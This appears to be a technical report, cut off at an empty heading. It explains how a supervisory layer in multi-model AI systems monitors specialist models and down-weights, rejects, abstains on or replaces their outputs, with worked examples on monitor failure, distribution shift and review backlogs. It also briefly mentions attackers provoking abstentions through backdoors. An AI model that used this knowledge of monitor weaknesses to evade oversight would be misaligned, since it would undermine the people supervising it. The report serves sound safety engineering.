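# Bounded mitigation in multi-model systems: what a supervisory layer may do when a specialist model looks unreliable

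## Specialists, the supervisory layer and its four actions

A multi-model system is software that runs several AI models and merges their outputs into one answer. Each model is usually a *specialist*, responsible for one kind of input, task or judgement. For example, a hospital system may have one specialist for heart traces and another for ultrasound reports. Specialists go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a drifting sensor, a blurred image or a question outside the training data. Many systems therefore include a *supervisory layer* (some authors call it a governance layer), which monitors the specialists and may change how the system uses their outputs.

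The layer can reduce a specialist's influence, discard its output, withhold any automatic answer, or hand the decision to a substitute. It also makes mistakes, which can turn a good answer into a bad one. *Bounded mitigation* means setting a limit on each of these actions in advance. The phrase appears in AInauten News' *Show HN* (2026), a summary of the MAVS-GC project, but such limits go by other names in most systems that have them.

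### From several outputs to one decision

Some multi-model systems choose a single model for each question. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which "judge" models rate the available models on qualities such as factual accuracy, and a "router" sends each question to the model that suits it. Other systems run several models on the same case and merge the results. *RetiDual-Select* (Han and De Wilde, 2026), for example, pairs a specialist for retinal scans with a medical generalist and multiplies the two models' probabilities.

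In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built and tested HetMedAgent, a system for heart patients that has all the usual parts. A coordinating language model reads the case and activates the specialists that fit the data, here one for electrocardiogram images and one for ultrasound reports. Each specialist returns a written finding and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, computed from the probabilities of the words it generated. The system then gives each finding a conflict score δ, which measures how far its meaning differs from that of the others, and weights each specialist in proportion to *c*(1 − δ). A reasoning model acts as the combiner and drafts a decision from the findings and their weights.

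That draft is the *reference decision*, the answer the system gives if the supervisory layer does not intervene. Before releasing it, HetMedAgent averages three quantities: how far the most confident specialist falls short of full confidence, the mean conflict between specialists, and how incoherent the draft's reasoning is. If the average exceeds 0.5, the case goes to a clinician. In a test on 613 past cases, 114 went to a clinician.

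### The signals the layer works from

The right answer is unknown when the layer decides, so it has to rely on diagnostic signals. The common ones are confidence, disagreement, input quality and past errors, and each has a known weakness.

Confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, since the specialist already produces it, but scores from different specialists are not directly comparable. *Auto-Fill* (2026), a system for predicting missing values, has three specialists whose confidence comes respectively from word probabilities, a probability the model states outright, and executing code, so a 0.8 from one does not mean the same as a 0.8 from another. The system calibrates the scores by fitting a curve for each specialist that maps raw scores to the accuracy observed on held-out data. This calibration holds only while new cases resemble that data. *Distribution shift*, a difference between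 the cases met in use and those on which the designers fitted models and thresholds, can make confidence unreliable as a warning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on models for satellite imagery. Confidence tracked correctness on clean images, but not reliably under the shifts in the test. The models made errors with high confidence, so deferring the low-confidence cases left those errors in place.

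Disagreement between models is an attractive warning sign because a supervisory layer can measure it without knowing the right answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a disagreement measure predicted errors better than a model's own uncertainty for 12 of 15 model pairs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But models often make the same errors, and comparing their answers doesn't detect those. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 2,485 pairs of language models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often when the models were more accurate. (If errors were independent and spread evenly, two wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time.) A single model can also repeat the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They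 Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs that drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Disagreement also doesn't show which model is at fault. HetMedAgent's cardiac tests involved only two specialists, and the distance between their findings is the same in both directions. The two specialists' conflict scores (δ) are therefore always equal, so the term (1 − δ) cancels and confidence alone determines which specialist gets more weight.

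Input checks use only the case, not the answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes detectors that learn the outline of the training data and flag whatever falls outside it. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decision systems built on language models, leaves distance from the reference data out of its estimate of error risk because some unfamiliar inputs are easy and some familiar-looking questions get confident wrong answers. It uses that distance only to choose which threshold to apply.

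A record of past errors is the most direct evidence of the four. *Governance-as-a-Service* (2025) makes interventions against an AI agent stricter according to that agent's history of rule violations. But the record arrives late. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) shows this in forecasts for Denmark. One forecasting model received 60% of the initial weight because it looked good on the short stretch of data used to set the starting weights, but it was harmful for Denmark. The supervising gate cut its weight to an average of 0.004 once losses came in, but the forecasts issued before then had already worsened performance by 5.0%.

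### Four actions on one case

Suppose three specialists monitor a pump, one reading vibration, one temperature and one electrical current. Their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they estimate the probability of a fault at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. The system stops the pump whenever the weighted average exceeds 0.5. Here the average is 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.58, so the reference decision is to stop. However, the supervisory layer has detected signs that the vibration sensor is loose.

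*Down-weighting* reduces a specialist's influence on the combined answer without removing it. If the layer halves the vibration model's weight to 0.25 and then renormalises (divides all three weights by their sum, 0.75, so they add up to one again), the average falls to 0.47 and the pump keeps running. The vibration evidence still makes up a third of the weighting, which is useful if the alarm was mistaken but a drawback if the sensor really is loose.

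*Rejecting* discards one specialist's output for the case at hand. The remaining weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and the average drops to 0.26. The system still answers automatically, but it loses all the information from the vibration model and relies more on two models that may be unable to detect a worn bearing.

*Abstaining* means giving no automatic answer and passing the case to a person or another process, such as a technician who goes to look at the pump. This avoids an automatic error but adds delay and labour and reduces *coverage*, the share of cases the system answers without abstaining. (HetMedAgent's coverage in the test above was 499 of 613, or 81%.) Some of the lost answers would have been right. In an experiment in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained with a penalty for wrong answers abstained on 154 mathematics problems. A version that almost never abstains attempted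 the same problems, solving 33.6% and getting 65.1% wrong. Abstaining was therefore the better policy on that set if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

*Falling back* hands the decision to a simpler or better-tested substitute, such as a fixed rule that stops the pump when the bearing passes a set temperature. Every case still gets a prompt answer, and engineers know well how the substitute behaves. However, the system loses whatever accuracy the three models added over the rule. The substitute is also not necessarily independent of the specialists. If the rule and the temperature specialist read the same thermometer, one broken thermometer disables both.

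| Action | Weights | Fault probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference decision) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.58 | Pump stops |
| Down-weight vibration by half | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.47 | Pump runs |
| Reject vibration | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.26 | Pump runs |
| Abstain | none | none | Technician decides |
| Fall back | none | none | Temperature rule decides |

Down-weighting reversed the decision here just as rejection did, although it sounds milder. The other two specialists average 0.26 and the vibration model is 0.64 higher, so if its normalised weight is *v*, the combined probability is 0.26 + 0.64*v*. This equals 0.5 at *v* = 0.375, which corresponds to cutting the original weight from 0.5 to 0.3, and any deeper cut reverses the decision. If the other two specialists had both reported 0.6, halving the same weight would have moved the average only from 0.75 to 0.70 and left the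 decision unchanged. Limiting a weight therefore does not limit the effect of changing it, which depends on how far the specialist is from the others and how close the average is to the threshold.

Yes-or-no votes widen the gap further. If stopping the pump takes more than half the total weight, the vibration model has a veto at first, because the other two together hold exactly half. After the halving, any two specialists can stop the pump, and the vibration model has no more power than the electrical one.

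The technical literature uses some of these words differently. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines a classifier "with a reject option" as one with an extra output that means "no answer". The classifier typically returns this output when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. In this report's terms, that is abstaining, because the whole system gives no answer, whereas rejecting removes one specialist and leaves the rest to decide. According to *Lost in the Fallback* (2026), "fallback" may mean abstention, a request for clarification, or delegation.

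### How the layer itself goes wrong

A *false alarm* occurs when the layer flags a specialist that is right, and a *missed failure* occurs when it does not flag one that is wrong. These terms describe the layer's judgement of a specialist, whereas *repair* and *harm* describe an intervention's effect on the final answer. A repair turns a wrong reference decision into a right one, and a harm does the reverse. Halving the weight was a repair if the pump's vibration sensor was loose and the pump is sound, but a harm if the sensor was fine and the bearing is about to seize.

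Whether an alarm is correct does not determine whether acting on it harms the answer. A false alarm does no harm when the other specialists reach the same decision anyway, but a correct alarm can do harm because removing a wrong specialist sometimes exposes an opposite error that the specialist had been cancelling out.

Han and De Wilde point out that the change in their system's accuracy equals repairs minus harms, divided by the number of cases. Thirty repairs and twenty harms in a thousand cases therefore raise accuracy by one percentage point, even though the layer made twenty cases worse. *EmotiQ* (2026), a system that sorts text by emotion, counts only the predictions that an intervention changed. Its "override precision" is the share of those that end up correct, and its "harm rate" is the share that were correct before and became wrong. A specialist may override a prediction only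 if its override precision on validation data is at least 0.65 and it meets other conditions.

Such tests use past data, and distribution shift makes both the layer and the specialists less reliable. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when a statistically certified threshold permits it. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of an unadjusted policy fell to 0.753. Correcting for the exact new mix restored precision to 0.935 but reduced coverage to 0.455. Shift is harder to handle when the inputs look the same but the right answers change. Monitoring caught a 2.5% change of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. A layer can therefore be wrong for a while without anyone noticing, and how much damage it does depends on what the system allows it to do in the meantime.

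### Kinds of bound

A *bound* is a limit set in advance on an intervention's size, scope, duration, frequency or reversibility. Envoy, a program that distributes requests over a pool of servers, illustrates several kinds. It temporarily ejects servers that keep failing, which puts them in much the same position as a rejected specialist. The defaults in Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)* cap the number of ejected servers at 10% of the pool. An ejection lasts 30 seconds multiplied by the number of times that server has been ejected, up to 300 seconds, so a fourth ejection lasts two minutes. Frequency is also limited, because the periodic analysis of which servers to eject or restore runs every 10 seconds. A stricter limit on frequency is a *dwell time*, the minimum time a system stays in one mode before it may switch again. Ejections are also reversible. If active health checks are running,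 one successful check returns the server to the pool early and clears its failure counts.

HetMedAgent limits how far each clinician review can move the threshold for escalation. The threshold rises by 0.001 if the clinician accepts the draft and falls by 0.001 if not, so one careless review has little effect. However, the rule does not cap the total change, and a hundred accepted drafts in a row would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6.

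A bound on scope limits which cases the layer may act on. In *EmotiQ*, a specialist trained to separate two emotions may change the base model's answer only when those two are the leading candidates and the margin between them is small. A bound can also limit the direction in which the layer changes the system's behavior. Once *SHIFT-JEV* detects a shift, it applies the more conservative of its certified thresholds, so the detection can make the system more cautious but not less.

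The remaining kind concerns who may authorise more. *CALM-AH* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects hesitancy in interview videos and changes its default answer only if three separate correction models all support the same alternative. In HetMedAgent, the authority belongs to the clinician, who may override any output, including those the system did not escalate.

Each of these limits leaves some real failures unaddressed. If 30% of the servers behind Envoy break at once, a 10% cap leaves two thirds of the broken ones in service. The cap limits the damage when a faulty detector flags healthy servers.

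## Theory: when an alarm justifies rejecting an answer or abstaining

The supervisory layer should decide whether to act on an alarm based on how often a flagged specialist is wrong, which is usually less often than the detector's quality suggests. Suppose a specialist is wrong in 5% of cases, and a detector flags 80% of its errors and 10% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the detector flags 40 of the specialist's 50 errors and 95 of its 950 correct answers. The specialist is therefore right in about 70% of the 135 flagged cases, which make up 13.5% of all cases. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are nineteen correct answers for every wrong one.

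### Replacing flagged answers

If the layer rejects the specialist's answer at every alarm, the system has to get an answer from somewhere else, such as the remaining specialists or a fallback. A substitute that is right on 85% of the flagged cases gets about 115 of the 135 right instead of 95, which adds about 2.0 points to the accuracy of the whole system. A substitute that is right on only 60% of them gets 81 right and costs 1.4 points. In general:

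change in accuracy = share of cases flagged × (substitute's accuracy on flagged cases − specialist's accuracy on flagged cases)

Replacement therefore helps only if the substitute is more accurate than the specialist on the flagged cases, which here means above 70.4%. The substitute's overall accuracy is a poor guide, because flagged cases are often hard for every model and models tend to make the same errors. A substitute that is right 90% of the time overall could easily be right less than 70% of the time on flagged cases.

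The same alarm also becomes less useful as the specialist improves:

| Specialist's error rate | Share of cases flagged | Specialist right when flagged | Effect of the 85% substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.0% | 33% | +12.4 points |
| 5% | 13.5% | 70% | +2.0 points |
| 1% | 10.7% | 93% | −0.8 points |

Upgrading the specialist can therefore make a helpful intervention harmful, even though the detector and the substitute are as good as before.

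When mistakes and substitutions have different consequences, the condition must use losses instead of accuracies. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) express it as a break-even error rate in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*. Let *L*r be the loss when the specialist answers correctly, *L*w the loss when it answers wrongly, and *L*a the average loss from the alternative action. Switching reduces the average loss only if the specialist's error rate on the flagged cases exceeds (*L*a − *L*r)/(*L*w − *L*r). With *L*r = 0 and *L*w = 1, this threshold equals *L*a. The flagged error rate of 29.6% therefore justifies switching to the better substitute above, which has a loss of 0.15, but not to the worse one, which has a loss of 0.40.

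Designers have to estimate these rates from test data, and only the flagged cases show what the intervention does. A trial of 200 cases would contain about 27 alarms. If the 85% substitute is equally reliable whether or not the specialist was right, it would produce about seven repairs and three harms, and roughly one such trial in eight would show no gain or a loss by chance. Jiang and colleagues derive how many samples a designer needs to tell whether intervening helps or hurts. The number grows with the inverse square of the margin above break-even. For FOLIO, a set of logic questions, they needed 1,898 examples and had 203. The best controller that decided case by case did slightly worse on FOLIO than always taking the same action (an average loss of 0.755 against 0.752). A cruder controller, which sorted the questions into a few groups and chose one action per group, reduced the loss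 to 0.720. With little data, it can be safer for the layer to choose one action for each category of cases than to judge each case separately.

### Chow's rule for abstaining

Abstaining doesn't require a better model, but it carries a penalty of its own. In 1970, C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked out when a system should abstain. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and *c* for an abstention. If the best available answer has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − *p*. Abstaining has the lower penalty when *c* < 1 − *p*, so the system should abstain when *p* < 1 − *c*.

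With an abstention penalty of *c* = 0.2, the system answers only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the system doesn't need the exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system should never abstain if *c* is above 0.5.

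The cost *c* has to include the reviewer's mistakes as well as time and delay. If a review costs 0.05 in labour and the reviewer is wrong in 10% of cases, *c* is 0.15. In the running example, the specialist is right in 70.4% of flagged cases, so passing them all to a person is better than accepting the specialist's answers as long as *c* is below 0.296.

Chow's derivation assumes *p* is known. If a specialist reports 0.95 but is right only 75% of the time, it will answer when the rule, with *c* = 0.2, calls for abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Real systems estimate their probabilities, so the rule is best treated as a target that a calibrated threshold approximates.

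### Risk against coverage

Raising the threshold makes the remaining answers more reliable and reduces their number. The usual measure of reliability is *selective risk*, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines as the average loss on the cases the system answers. When every error counts the same, this is the error rate among answered cases. If the system in the running example abstains at every alarm, then per thousand cases it withholds 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones. It gives the other 865 answers, of which 10 are wrong, so selective risk falls from 5% to 1.2% and coverage falls to 86.5%.

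Chow also found diminishing returns: according to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), the first abstentions remove the most error and later ones less. Results from *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) show how much this depends on the confidence signal. The study ranked medical questions by two language models' confidence and measured the error rate when each model answered only the most confident 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. From those figures one can work out the error rate within each fifth of the questions:

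| Questions, ordered by confidence | Qwen in English, error rate | Jais in Arabic, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident fifth | 65% | 73% |
| Second | 62% | 76% |
| Third | 49% | 71% |
| Fourth | 34% | 73% |
| Most confident fifth | 10% | 54% |

For every 100 English questions, withholding the fifth of answers in which Qwen is least confident avoids 13 errors and loses 7 correct answers. Withholding the next least confident fifth would avoid about 7 more errors and lose another 13 correct answers. If an abstention is counted as 0.4 of an error, Qwen should answer only the most confident two fifths under Chow's rule. For Jais in Arabic, accuracy is nearly the same across the four least confident fifths, so moderate abstention discards questions mostly at random.

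A designer can set the threshold by assigning a loss to abstention, by fixing a maximum selective risk, or by fixing a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule: the system answers when the expected loss is below a threshold and abstains when it is above (cases exactly on the threshold may need to be decided at random). In bounded mitigation, a cap on abstentions is a minimum coverage, so imposing one only moves the threshold, and the system still abstains first on the cases with the highest expected loss.

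The cap on abstention has to be a hard limit, though. In *DEGRE* (2026), Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues trained a small network to decide when a group of medical-image models should abstain. They chose its threshold by adding up penalties for missing a target accuracy of 99%, missing a target abstention rate of 5%, and poor calibration. Their method abstained on 3% to 8% of cases across six datasets. A competing method based on an "energy" score abstained on at least 90% of cases in five of the six, and with five-model groups it abstained on every case in two of them. A penalty for missing a target abstention rate may not prevent this, because a large enough improvement elsewhere in the sum can outweigh it.

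### What learning to defer guarantees

Chow's *c* is the same for every case, but a human expert is better at some cases than others. *Learning to defer* accounts for this by training the decision to hand over on examples of the expert's work. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that if consulting the expert carries no penalty and all errors are equally bad, the ideal policy defers when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right should keep a case if the expert's chance is 55%, but a model with a 90% chance should defer if the expert's is 97%.

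Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, set out a policy that defers to an expert only when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least *c*, the cost of consulting the expert. Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, apply the same idea to several models, each with its own error penalty and consultation cost, and send each question to the model with the lowest expected cost. Both rules apply the condition for replacing flagged answers to one case at a time.

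These methods guarantee *consistency*, meaning that minimising the training objective leads to the ideal policy if the learner can represent that policy and has unlimited data drawn independently from the same distribution as future cases. Consistency does not bound the error rate of a system trained on, say, 5,000 examples. The guarantee also doesn't cover an expert who gets tired or cases that change. Soen and colleagues note that simple confidence-based deferral can fail under distribution shift and when the expert is specialised.

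Training a model and its deferral rule together can leave the model unable to handle the cases it defers, which matters when deferrals are capped. In an example by Mozannar and Sontag, the data contain two groups of cases, and the expert classifies one of them perfectly. The best simple model ignores that group and concentrates on the other. This works as long as the expert is available. If the review queue is full and the system has to answer for the expert's group itself, it will use a model that never learned those cases. Adding a deferral rule to a model already trained on all the cases avoids this problem, though the system may be less accurate while the expert is available.

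### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal* methods guarantee a stated success rate for any model, without assuming that its confidence is accurate. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, an engineer working with a model that predicts a number might set aside 99 cases that the model has not trained on and record the size of its error on each. For a 90% guarantee, the engineer takes the 90th smallest error as a margin and reports every new prediction plus or minus that margin. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the margin at least 90% of the time.

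The argument rests on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give the general theorem, in which a target of 1 − α replaces the 90%. The promise is an average over all cases. A model can meet it by being nearly always within the margin on easy cases and often outside it on hard ones, which are the ones a supervisory layer cares about. (Conformal papers call the success rate "coverage", which is a different quantity from the share of cases a system answers.)

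The guarantee also doesn't automatically apply to the answers a system chooses to give. With language models, a conformal method may produce a set of candidate answers that contains an acceptable one with 90% probability. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this guarantee from one on the error rate among individually accepted answers. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) comes closer to controlling that error rate by choosing a confidence threshold that keeps the probability of a confident wrong answer below a level α. But this probability is calculated over all cases, including those where the system abstains. If α is 5% and the system answers half of its cases, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong.

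Newer methods bound the error rate among accepted answers directly. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one called LEC, which requires the expected number of wrong accepted answers to be at most α times the expected number of accepted answers. This is the relevant guarantee for abstention, though it too depends on calibration cases that resemble the cases in use.

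### Why distribution shift breaks the guarantee

If new cases are harder than the calibration cases, more of their errors fall near the top of the ranking, and more than one in ten exceed the margin. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that, for its own method, the guarantee falls from 1 − α to no less than 1 − α − ρ. Here ρ is the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A shift of 0.15 therefore reduces a 90% guarantee to 75%.

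This helps only if someone knows ρ. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that estimating it directly is impractical without the two distributions' densities, and that no guarantee can hold for arbitrary new data. Barber and colleagues give recent calibration cases more weight, which limits the loss of coverage when conditions drift gradually. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted intervals stayed close to it.

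Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested a model that predicts how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The test molecules had unfamiliar structures, and only the calibration cases were varied. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 84.1% of the time when calibrated on familiar structures and 90.4% when calibrated on unfamiliar ones. Under the familiar calibration, a related procedure for picking promising molecules had a false-pick rate of 30.3%, against a target of at most 20%. The better calibration required 428 labelled molecules of the unfamiliar kind, which a system that has just met a new shift won't have. Shift did not hurt on a second dataset, about which molecules cross into the brain, where the success rate stayed above target under both calibrations. Elsewhere it has caused serious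 problems, for instance when review thresholds failed on degraded images.

The same experiment also shows that better calibration can correct how often a system abstains but can't fix a signal that picks out the wrong cases. Conformal calibration widened or narrowed every interval by the same amount, so the same molecules still had the widest intervals and the system would have abstained on the same cases. These were mainly molecules whose closest relatives in the training data had widely varying values, rather than novel molecules. When Srivastava and Kassetty dropped the 20% of molecules with the widest intervals and picked the 124 most promising of the rest, the share of real hits fell from 61.5% to 59.1%.

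### Total utility as abstentions rise

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, give a simple formula for the usefulness of a whole system that abstains in a share *a* of cases:

*u*total = (1 − *a*) · *u*model + *a* · *u*fallback

Here *u*model is the model's average utility, and *u*fallback is the average utility of whatever handles the remaining cases. If the model is better than the fallback, each further abstention lowers the total by the same amount.

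The formula treats the model as equally useful on every case it answers, and the Qwen results make it possible to test this. Let utility be accuracy, and suppose the fallback is right on half of all questions, whichever they are. Qwen averages 56.1%, so according to the formula abstaining can only do harm. The last column uses Qwen's measured accuracy on the questions it would still answer:

| Abstention rate | Total, constant model accuracy | Total, measured model accuracy |
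|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| 20% | 0.549 | 0.591 |
| 40% | 0.537 | 0.615 |
| 60% | 0.524 | 0.613 |
| 80% | 0.512 | 0.580 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The total rises by more than five points before it falls, because the system first hands over the questions that Qwen handles worst. A fallback that is less accurate than Qwen on average can therefore still be worth using, as long as the layer limits how often the fallback is used. The fallback's accuracy probably also varies between questions. It only has to exceed 35% on the fifth of questions where Qwen is least confident, but those questions may be hard for the fallback as well.

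The simple formula does work when abstention is only weakly related to difficulty. Jais's accuracy in Arabic rises only from 30.8% to 34.2% when it drops the 40% of questions it is least confident about, and a faulty detector that raises alarms at random would give no improvement. A safer formula lets risk vary with coverage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines utility as coverage × (1 − risk − τ), where τ is the accuracy at which answering is worth as much as abstaining, and abstaining scores zero. At τ = 0.7, Qwen scores −0.14 if it answers everything and +0.04 if it answers only the fifth of questions it is most confident about.

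### When the reviewers run out of time

Lorenz and colleagues give a matching formula for cost: the total is the model's cost plus the abstention rate *a* times the fallback's cost. They estimate that a human takes about a thousand times as long as an automated system to classify an item. If costs follow the same ratio, raising the abstention rate from 5% to 10% almost doubles the total.

The more urgent problem is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose the system in the running example handles 10,000 cases a day and sends every flagged one to a person. That makes 1,350 reviews a day, and 25 reviewers who handle 60 cases each can manage 1,500. Then a software update makes the detector oversensitive, and it flags 25% of correct answers instead of 10%. Alarms rise to 2,775 a day, so the queue grows by 1,275 a day and reaches 6,375 cases after five days. Once engineers have repaired the detector,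 the reviewers have room for only 150 extra cases a day, so clearing the backlog takes about six weeks. To keep up during the fault, they would have had to cut the time per case from eight minutes to just over four.

Waymo's driverless cars had this kind of backlog in their requests for human confirmation. Lorenz and colleagues showed that an attacker can also provoke abstentions, so it is not safe to plan around the highest rate seen in normal operation.

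A cap of 1,500 reviews a day would have kept the queue from growing. A more gradual method is to abstain less readily as the queue lengthens. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a language model backed by a limited pool of experts. The system hands a case to an expert when the probability that the model is right falls below 1 − *M*/*c*ₑ, where *c*ₑ is the cost of an error and *M* is the cost of adding one more case to the queue, including the delay for later cases. This is Chow's rule with a *c* that depends on the backlog. If an error costs 10 and congestion raises *M* from 1 to 4, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.6. The system hands over nothing when the queue is full.

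Waiting costs grow faster than the queue. In the version of the model where experts finish at most one case per round, the expected waiting cost of clearing *b* cases is proportional to *b*(*b* + 1), so it is nearly four times as high for a queue of 20 as for a queue of 10. The policy assumes that experts are always right, which is doubtful when they are working through a long backlog. The number of experts also varies. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which deals with content moderation, treats fluctuating reviewer capacity as part of the problem.

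A cap doesn't settle what to do with the other 1,275 flagged cases a day. The supervisory layer could release the specialist's own answers, which are right in 86% of flagged cases during this fault because all the extra alarms are false. The 85% substitute, which was an improvement in normal operation, would now do slightly worse. If the detector were working normally and the specialist's error rate had jumped from 5% to 25%, the detector would raise almost the same number of alarms, 2,750 a day, but the specialist would be right in only 27% of flagged cases. The substitute would then be much better than the specialist's own answers, provided it kept its accuracy.

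Unlike the number of alarms, reviewers' findings can distinguish these two situations. Reviewers would overturn about 14% of the specialist's flagged answers in the first situation and 73% in the second, so a random sample of a hundred flagged cases would show within hours which situation the system is in. A system at its cap should therefore reserve some review time for such a sample and use the result to decide what to do with the overflow. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system finds out whether an answer was right only when an expert has reviewed it, so if it wrongly trusts the specialist on some type of case, it can stop getting the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Their algorithm counters this by using a deliberately low estimate of the specialist's accuracy until enough reviews have come in.

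## Theory: reducing a specialist's weight without silencing it

A supervisory layer that down-weights a specialist has to decide how much to cut the weight and how quickly to restore it. *Prediction with expert advice*, a branch of learning theory, has rules for both, provided the system receives the right answer after each case. An "expert" in this theory is any source of predictions, so the specialists in a multi-model system qualify. The rules' guarantees hold for every possible sequence of cases, so they remain valid under distribution shift, which breaks conformal guarantees.

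### The multiplicative update

In each round the specialists make their predictions, the system combines them by weight, and then the right answer arrives. Each specialist incurs a loss between 0 (right) and 1 (completely wrong). The standard rule, which Lu and Zhang (2019) set out in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, is:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss), divided by the sum of these products over all specialists

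Here η is the *learning rate*. With η = 0.5, a specialist with a loss of 1 keeps 61% of its weight before the division, and one with no loss keeps all of it. A single round can therefore change the ratio between two weights by a factor of at most 1.65. The total change has no such limit, and ten such rounds change the ratio by a factor of 148. The per-round limit does not hold when answers arrive in batches. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026), the weights stay constant during a batch and then change according to its cumulative loss, so ten bad cases in one batch have their full effect in a single step.

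*Regret* is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single specialist in hindsight. If the system's loss in each round is the weighted average of the specialists' losses, its regret is at most (ln *d*)/η + η*T*/8, where *d* is the number of specialists, *T* is the number of rounds and η is the learning rate. For three specialists and 1,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.09 and the bound is 23, or 0.023 per round. With the best learning rate for 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to 0.007 per round. Squared error allows a much stronger bound. The results in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) imply that η = 0.5 keeps the regret with three specialists below 2.2, however many rounds there are.

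The regret bound has two limitations for a supervisory layer. It bounds only how much worse the system does than the best specialist, so if every specialist is wrong in 40% of cases, the system may be too. It also applies to the weighted average, but many systems turn that average into a yes-or-no decision. If wrong specialists hold 51% of the weight, the average has a loss of 0.51, but the decision is wrong and has a loss of 1. The number of wrong decisions can therefore be up to twice the total loss of the weighted average.

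### Specialists that sit out some rounds

A specialist often has nothing to contribute, as when an ultrasound model is given a patient who has had no ultrasound. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) calls such a specialist "asleep" for that round. The system averages only the awake specialists' predictions. Once the correct answer is known, the system updates the awake specialists' weights, rescales them so that their total is the same as before, and leaves the sleeping specialists' weights unchanged.

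Suppose the pump's electrical model, with a weight of 0.2, is silent in a round when the vibration model (0.5) is wrong and the temperature model (0.3) is right. With η = 0.5, the two awake models end up with about 0.40 each, and the electrical model keeps its 0.2. If the system had recorded a loss of zero for the silent model, its weight would have risen to 0.25 even though it had made no prediction. Mourtada and Maillard describe another way to get a neutral result, the "abstention trick", in which the system treats a silent specialist as if it had made the same prediction as the combination.

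Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, compare the system with each specialist only on the rounds in which that specialist is awake. They prove that some strategy keeps the system's total loss on those rounds at most (ln *N*)/η above the specialist's own, for all *N* specialists at once. For squared error η can be 2, so with three specialists the margin is 0.55. If a specialist is awake in only 50 of 10,000 cases, the system's total loss on those 50 cases is still at most 0.55 above the specialist's.

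The same treatment works for rejection. When the layer discards a specialist's output for one case, the specialist is treated as asleep for that round, and the rejection alone is no reason to change its weight. If the layer still scores the discarded output once the correct answer is known, it can also check whether the rejection was a mistake.

### Recovery after a bad spell

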